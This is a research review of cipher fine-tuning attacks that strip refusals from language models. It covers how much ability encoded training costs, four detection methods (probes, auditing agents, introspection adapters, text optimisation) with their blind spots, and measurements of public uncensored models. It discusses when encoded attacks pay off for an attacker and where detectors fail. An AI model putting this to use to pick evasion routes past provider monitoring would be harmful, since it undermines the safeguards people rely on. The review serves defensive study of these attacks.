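Models trained on encoded data usually still refuse harmful requests in plain language. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained eight such models, using two base models and four encodings. All eight often gave harmful answers to encoded requests, but only one gave more than a negligible number to plain ones. The training can therefore reduce helpfulness in two separate ways. It can worsen answers to ordinary requests, a side effect that standard benchmarks can measure. It can also lower the quality of encoded answers, which matters more to an attacker but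 doesn't show up on those benchmarks.

### Why encoded data should reduce ability

Encoded data combine a large distribution mismatch with the extra training needed to learn an unfamiliar form, and both could damage ordinary skills.

Encoded answers may also be worse than plain ones, because the model has to work out the content while writing it in an unfamiliar form. Without special training, the models of 2025 had difficulty with the encoding alone. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models could decode only encodings common in pretraining text. They failed on one simple encoding partly because it made the text nearly eight times as long in tokens. In *CipherBank* (2025), GPT-4o's decoding score fell from 9.5 for passages averaging 70 characters to 4.5 for those averaging 182.

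Neither result shows how much difficulty models still have with encoded text after fine-tuning, and newer models handle it better. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 learned an unfamiliar encoding from a few examples in its prompt.

### The loss on ordinary requests

The most detailed scores come from a related study that did not remove refusals. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to hide a secret from the prompt inside ordinary-looking text. They then tested the models in plain language on six standard benchmarks: MMLU, school science, common-sense continuation, truthfulness, ambiguous pronouns and school mathematics.

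| Model | Average of six tests, before → after (%) | School mathematics, before → after (%) | Retained helpfulness, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 → 67.7 | 87.6 → 83.9 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 63.6 | 71.2 → 70.7 | 0.95 |
| Ministral-8B | 67.3 → 60.9 | 78.6 → 66.8 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6 → 71.3 | 88.2 → 86.6 | 0.98 |
| Phi-4-14B | 72.1 → 71.3 | 88.2 → 88.2 | 0.99 |

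The average loss ranged from 0.8 to 6.4 points. Only 14 of the 30 individual changes in Westphal and colleagues' results are within two points either way, although they describe most of the changes as that small. All five models did worse on MMLU and on the truthfulness test, where the average fall was 4.9 points. Ministral's loss in mathematics is too large to be sampling error.

The two larger models lost the least, but this is weak evidence that size helps a model retain ability. The two Qwen models lost almost the same amount, 1.5 and 1.3 points, while the three 8-billion-parameter models differed widely. The model family seems to matter at least as much as size.

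These results probably understate the loss from training on encoded data alone. The training mixture also contained ordinary mathematics and instruction-following examples, and Westphal and colleagues credit the mixture with preserving the models' abilities. Five of the six tests are also multiple-choice, so they can miss a decline in written answers. But the team did not train comparison models on the same amount of plain text, so the encoding may not have caused the whole loss.

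The eight models trained by Hu and colleagues kept their plain-language refusals after encoded training. They would probably have lost these refusals if the training had changed their responses to all kinds of text. This is indirect evidence that encoded training can leave ordinary behaviour largely unchanged, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that two behaviours conflict only if they share requests. But the models may still have lost other skills, and Hu and colleagues report no ordinary benchmark scores for them.

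### The loss on encoded requests

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of ability in earlier work as moderate. The team tried to reproduce that work's results on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, with questions in both encoded and plain text, but failed on small models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned too poorly in encoded text to be useful to an attacker. The gap in performance between encoded and plain text narrowed as models grew, so the team used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for its main experiments.

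The choice of test could explain part of the narrowing. Large models already answer most school science questions correctly in plain text, so their plain-text scores have little room to rise, while their encoded scores can still improve. The gap could remain wide on harder tasks, and Youstra and colleagues leave open whether the trend holds for those tasks and for stronger models.

Their choice of encodings also favours a small measured loss. They dropped two more complex encodings from their benchmark because the 70-billion-parameter model could not produce harmful answers in them after fine-tuning. A loss measured only on the remaining encodings leaves out attacks in which the model became useless to the attacker.

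Hu and colleagues likewise note that the effect needs "somewhat more capable models", and they used models with 14 and 31 billion parameters. Fourteen billion is small by 2026 standards, so this requirement excludes few models that an attacker would want to use. Hu and colleagues graded the decoded answers with StrongREJECT, and the high rate of harmful answers suggests that the models could write encoded text that was detailed, though not necessarily correct.

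The hidden-secret models show how small mistakes in an unfamiliar form add up. They got between 96.8 and 97.8 per cent of the bits right, but reproduced the whole 32-bit secret in only 37.5 to 61.5 per cent of attempts. If each bit had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the whole secret would be correct 38 per cent of the time. A reader can often guess a damaged word in encoded prose, but a mistake in a quantity or a line of code is harder to repair.

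### Four ways to detect the altered models

Youstra and colleagues used a probe to monitor the model's internal activity on each request. Egler and colleagues gave a language model access to the training file, the original model and the altered one, and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights that makes an altered model describe its own learned behaviors.

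Hu and colleagues instead search for a plain-language description of what the training data teach. Their method keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for a standing instruction s that makes the completions as probable as possible:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s, u_i;\ \theta)$$

The training data pairs requests with completions, as in ordinary fine-tuning. An instruction to be harmful should predict harmful completions better than a neutral instruction does, even if the provider cannot read the completions. The search for such an instruction first finds a string of numbers that works as one. It then prompts the model to express the numbers in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The model must already be able to decode the data, which would otherwise look like noise.

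| Defence | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe (Youstra and colleagues) | 96.8 to 100% of encoded harmful requests, depending on the encoding | Low to moderate; 99.6 to 100% of test cases on harmless fine-tuned models classified correctly |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | 56.2% of audits, over eight attacks of which two were encoded | 1% of audits |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | 57.8% of runs on nine encoded models | High, with no rate for harmless fine-tuned models |
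| Text optimisation (Hu and colleagues) | At least one of four runs in all eight combinations of model and encoding | No rate for harmless encoded data |

The probe had the best results, and it still worked fairly well on new encodings. It caught 99.5 per cent of harmful requests in a kind of encoding it had not been trained on. A separate language model instructed to look for hidden messages caught between 46 and 100 per cent, depending on the encoding.

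But the encoded test requests were all harmful, so a detector that flagged all encoded text would have scored just as well. Doing so might be acceptable for a provider whose customers have no legitimate use for encodings, but the test result does not show that the probe detects harm. Youstra and colleagues also did not test the probe against attackers who adapt their training to avoid detection.

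The auditing agent's detection rate of 56.2 per cent depends heavily on a single audit. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits of harmless fine-tuned models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. Allowing no false alarms reduced detection to 6.2 per cent. When a chief auditor reviewed ten separate audits, it detected 49.4 per cent of attacks with no false alarms. Some high scores for harmless models were also justified, because the training had weakened their refusals.

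Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate may be too high where attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would flag about six of them and 100 harmless jobs at the rates in the table, so roughly 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. A provider could use the agent to choose jobs for closer review, but not to reject customers automatically.

The introspection adapter identified seven of the nine encoded models at least once in five runs. Shenoy and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of five guesses matched the hidden behaviour, which is a generous standard. They acknowledge that the adapter often wrongly reports habits from its own training. However, none of that training involved encoded text or the removal of refusals, so the result is evidence that altered models carry some general trace of what they have learned.

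Text optimisation also has an unknown false-alarm rate. As a control, Hu and colleagues repeated the search with models that had not learned the encodings, and got a neutral instruction in all but one case. This shows that the method depends on the model having learned the encoding, but the control data were still harmful, so the control did not test for false alarms on harmless data. In a separate experiment on randomly chosen ordinary data, the search almost always produced generic instructions.

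With Google's Gemma model, the search often produced statements about refusing harmful requests, which Hu and colleagues counted as references to harmful topics. A customer training a model to refuse such requests could trigger the same alarm, so a provider would need to distinguish the two cases before acting on the alarm.

### Whether the loss protects anyone

*Trojan-Speak* reports that earlier methods of encoded training lowered models' scores on reasoning tests by more than 25 per cent, but that a newer method lowers them by less than 5 per cent in models with at least 14 billion parameters. It also reports that detectors based on a model's internal activity still catch almost all of the hidden content. The size of the loss therefore depends on the training method, and providers of fine-tuning services cannot rely on it to limit what an attacker gains.

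The protection a given loss offers also depends on the available open models, which an attacker can alter without encoding anything. Suppose a provider's closed model scores 80 on some task and the best open model scores 62 after plain safety removal. If the closed model keeps three-quarters of its ability after encoded training, it scores 60, and the attacker is better off with the open model. If it keeps 95 per cent, it scores 76, and the attacker gains by using the fine-tuning service.

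Better models will probably reduce the loss further. A 70-billion-parameter model could not handle two of the encodings in 2025, but its successors may, and Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn increasingly sophisticated encodings. The same progress helps defenders, since an auditor that can learn an encoding from the training file can use it to test the altered model. Egler and colleagues describe this ability as an improvement on the models of 2024. It was less reliable for one of their two encodings, which required the auditor to keep track of longer passages.

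## Measurements of publicly released fine-tuned models

People fine-tune open models and publish the results. These models are a useful check on laboratory experiments because they are made with the datasets and methods people use in practice. Surveys have counted thousands of public models without refusals, but researchers have tested the ordinary abilities of very few.

### A test of public Llama and Qwen models

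Han and Takahashi (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Before proposing a way to restore lost refusals, they tested how far public fine-tunes had drifted from the original models.

Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found 2,688 models derived from four popular original models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards (descriptions published with the models) contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to assess whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. They hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented models, including models for coding, cybersecurity and content filtering, and some with their refusals removed. They tested 12 models derived from two of the small originals and, after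 a similar search, eight derived from two larger ones.

The tests use 15 public benchmarks, grouped into four measures. Each runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

- Safety reflects how often a model declines harmful requests.
- Cyber reflects how often it declines to help with cyberattacks.
- Excessive refusal has a misleading name, since a high score means few needless refusals.
- General ability is average accuracy on samples of MMLU and BBH.

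| Original model | Altered versions | General ability, original → average altered version | Average loss (points) | Retained helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8 | 16.9 → 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 31.2 → 22.0 | 9.2 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 36.5 → 23.1 | 13.4 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 51.4 → 43.0 | 8.5 | 0.84 |

These losses are much larger than those in the shadow-alignment study, where no model's average fell by more than a point. But most of the altered versions were made for harmless purposes, so the averages describe public fine-tuning in general and not safety removal. The first row also counts Llama's base model as an altered version, and leaving it out reduces the average loss to 9.0 points.

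The scores for the smallest Llama are too low to measure knowledge. A model that guessed at random on MMLU and got every BBH problem wrong would average 12.5, well above the altered versions' 7.3, so many of their answers must have been unusable rather than just wrong. Every model received the same standing instructions, including one to follow any required answer format exactly, and a model fine-tuned on a different format may have performed poorly under them. Han and Takahashi regard the small models' general scores as weak evidence and rely more on those of the larger models.

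Needless refusals also affected helpfulness, and the average excessive-refusal score changed in opposite directions in the two small families. It fell from 46.4 to 26.3 in the versions of Qwen3-1.7B but rose from 27.4 to 30.0 in those of Llama-3.2-1B. One of the Qwen versions is a content filter, designed to give verdicts on text, so its poor performance as an assistant may not be a defect.

### Models advertised as having no refusals

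Four of the altered models had cards that described the removal of refusals. They did not decline together.

| Original model | Method on the model card | Fall in safety score (points) | Fall in general ability (points) | Retained helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Direct edit of the weights | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Small set of added weights | −3.8 | 6.7 | 0.82 |
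| Qwen3.5-27B | Removal of a refusal direction | 6.4 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Added weights in the later layers | 0.3 | 10.5 | 0.80 |

General ability was measured on about 800 questions, so each drop has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points. The two smaller drops could therefore be due to chance, but the two larger ones probably are not. The two models with the smaller drops are the ones made with refusal ablation. This agrees with Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that ablation hardly affects answer quality, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

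The four models fine-tuned for coding, a harmless specialisation, lost an average of 15.7 points of general ability (range 12.4 to 20.9), compared with 4.8 for the four without refusals. The maker of the worst coding model had also deleted some of its weights, which may explain part of its loss. Even so, the comparison supports the view that narrow training damages general skill whether or not its content is harmful.

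The safety scores hardly changed, so some of the advertised removals may have had little effect, which would make a small loss of ability unsurprising. By this measure, the altered Llama-3.1-8B was slightly safer than the original. But the standing instructions told every model to refuse unsafe requests, which may have restored some refusals. The scoring was also noisy, since three language models judged each answer and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of items. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that measures of refusal and harmfulness agree less in smaller models, possibly because their answers are less coherent.

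### What model cards say about the data

None of the four cards lists a training dataset. The two makers who used ablation may have had no completions to describe. The cards for the other two models omit whether the data consisted of harmful pairs, who wrote the answers, what the maker mixed in, and how long the training lasted. Readers therefore cannot use the cards to explain why one of these two models lost 6.7 points and the other 10.5.

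Model cards for public models typically don't document the training dataset. Of the 1,298 cards for small models that Han and Takahashi examined, 82 per cent documented the task and a similar share documented the method, but only 28 per cent documented the dataset. About 5 per cent documented all four items they looked for. The figures for all public models are probably lower, because Han and Takahashi had already discarded cards without the relevant keywords.

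Even when a model card names the training dataset, the dataset may explain little of the loss in general ability. One developer trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, which it labels as harmful. The general ability score fell by 5.9 points for the Qwen model and by 31.2 points, to 5.3, for the Llama model. Both model cards list ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so the difference must come from the original model, its size or unreported training settings.

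The label "harmful" also seems misleading. Both models refused more harmless requests than their originals, scoring about 19 points lower on excessive refusal (a lower score means more refusals), and several of their published answers to harmful requests are refusals. This behaviour suggests that the data taught them to refuse at least some of the time, so it may be wrong to count them as cases of safety removal based on the dataset's name.

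A model's history can also be unclear. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified and redistributed many times. Comparing such a model with the official original measures the combined effect of all the modifications, and the model card may describe only the last one.

### Larger surveys

Three surveys cover far more models but provide little information about their ability on ordinary tasks. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with refusals removed that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It classified the models from their published descriptions and did not test them. Of those descriptions, 21 per cent did not indicate which technique was used to remove refusals.

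In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards. Model descriptions were often incomplete, so they inferred a model's status partly from its links to other models and datasets. They tested a sample of 84 on 55 harmful prompts. These models answered 69 per cent of the prompts without using a refusal phrase, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models with safeguards. The full count includes some base models that never had safety training and so cannot be compared before and after its removal.

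*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed 8,608 repositories and tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. Sokhansanj concludes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but did not test any of them on such tasks.

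The closest evidence in that survey is the rate of complete failure. The modified models gave nonsensical replies to 2.6 per cent of the prompts and produced errors on another 0.6 per cent, while the unmodified models did neither. These rates suggest that few of the models were badly broken, but a model can lose much of its skill in mathematics or writing without producing nonsense. Some of the 20 models were also compressed or merged with other models, and either change could cause failures by itself.

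*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports ability scores for four models before and after refusal ablation. The MMLU losses were 0.0, 0.1, 1.1 and 3.6 points. On a shortened mathematics test, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 9.2. The model with the largest MMLU loss also had the largest loss in mathematics, so ablation may have damaged it. But the mathematics test has only about 100 questions, too few to rule out chance for a drop of that size. Results from ablation also cannot show how the choice of training data affects ability.

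### What public models add

Laboratory studies have neglected some of the practices used to make public models. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content and another 161 from which someone had removed refusals or other safety-related material. Most experiments on deliberate safety removal use harmful pairs. Their results may not apply to models trained on the filtered datasets, which may contain nothing harmful and may look much like ordinary instruction data.

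According to 10a Labs, one automated ablation tool, which appeared in late 2025, accounted for 54 per cent of new original models in the first months of 2026. If most makers now remove refusals without training on completions, the composition of training data matters less for new models than it did for those released in 2023.

Many users also run a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model instead of the original. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. Compression can reduce accuracy, so a downloaded copy may be less helpful than a test of the original suggests. Assessors should test the full version to measure the worst case, and should also test the popular compressed formats if they want to measure typical use.

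### Confounding and selection

Public models differ in their data, training method, original model and maker's skill all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data as a controlled experiment can. For example, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools lost 0.6 points of general ability, while a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained by imitation on a related task lost 8.7. The difference is consistent with models forgetting less when they learn from their own answers, but the original models, datasets and makers also differed, and the Llama model had a lower score to begin with.

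Comparing models made from the same original removes only one of these differences. The two versions of Qwen3.5-27B with refusals removed lost 0.1 and 10.5 points. The original model cannot explain that gap, but the method, the data or the maker's skill could.

Selective publication can distort the evidence further. Suppose that attempts to remove refusals lower a model's helpfulness score by 10 points on average, that the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that makers publish only the better half of their models. The published models would have an average loss of about 6 points. That figure would be accurate for the models people can download, but it would underestimate the loss to expect from a first attempt.

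Selection can also create a false trade-off. If compliance and ability were unrelated, but makers published only models that were good at one or the other, or both, then every published model with low compliance would be capable, while only some of the highly compliant ones would be. Compliance would then seem to reduce ability even though it had no effect.

No survey has measured how many failed models go unpublished. Makers do release some poor ones, including the Llama model with a general score of 5.3 and a coding version of Qwen3.5-27B that answered one test prompt with a string of symbols. Han and Takahashi also selected for well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most, so they warn against treating their averages as rates for all public models.

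Comparing models from one prolific maker could separate some of these causes. 10a Labs describes a maker who applied the same automated tool to 72 families of models in 79 days. Testing those models against their originals would show how much the original model matters, because the maker and method would be nearly constant. Isolating the effect of data would require several versions of one original, trained by the same maker in the same way on different, documented datasets. Most makers in the survey could not supply these, since 61 per cent had published only one model.
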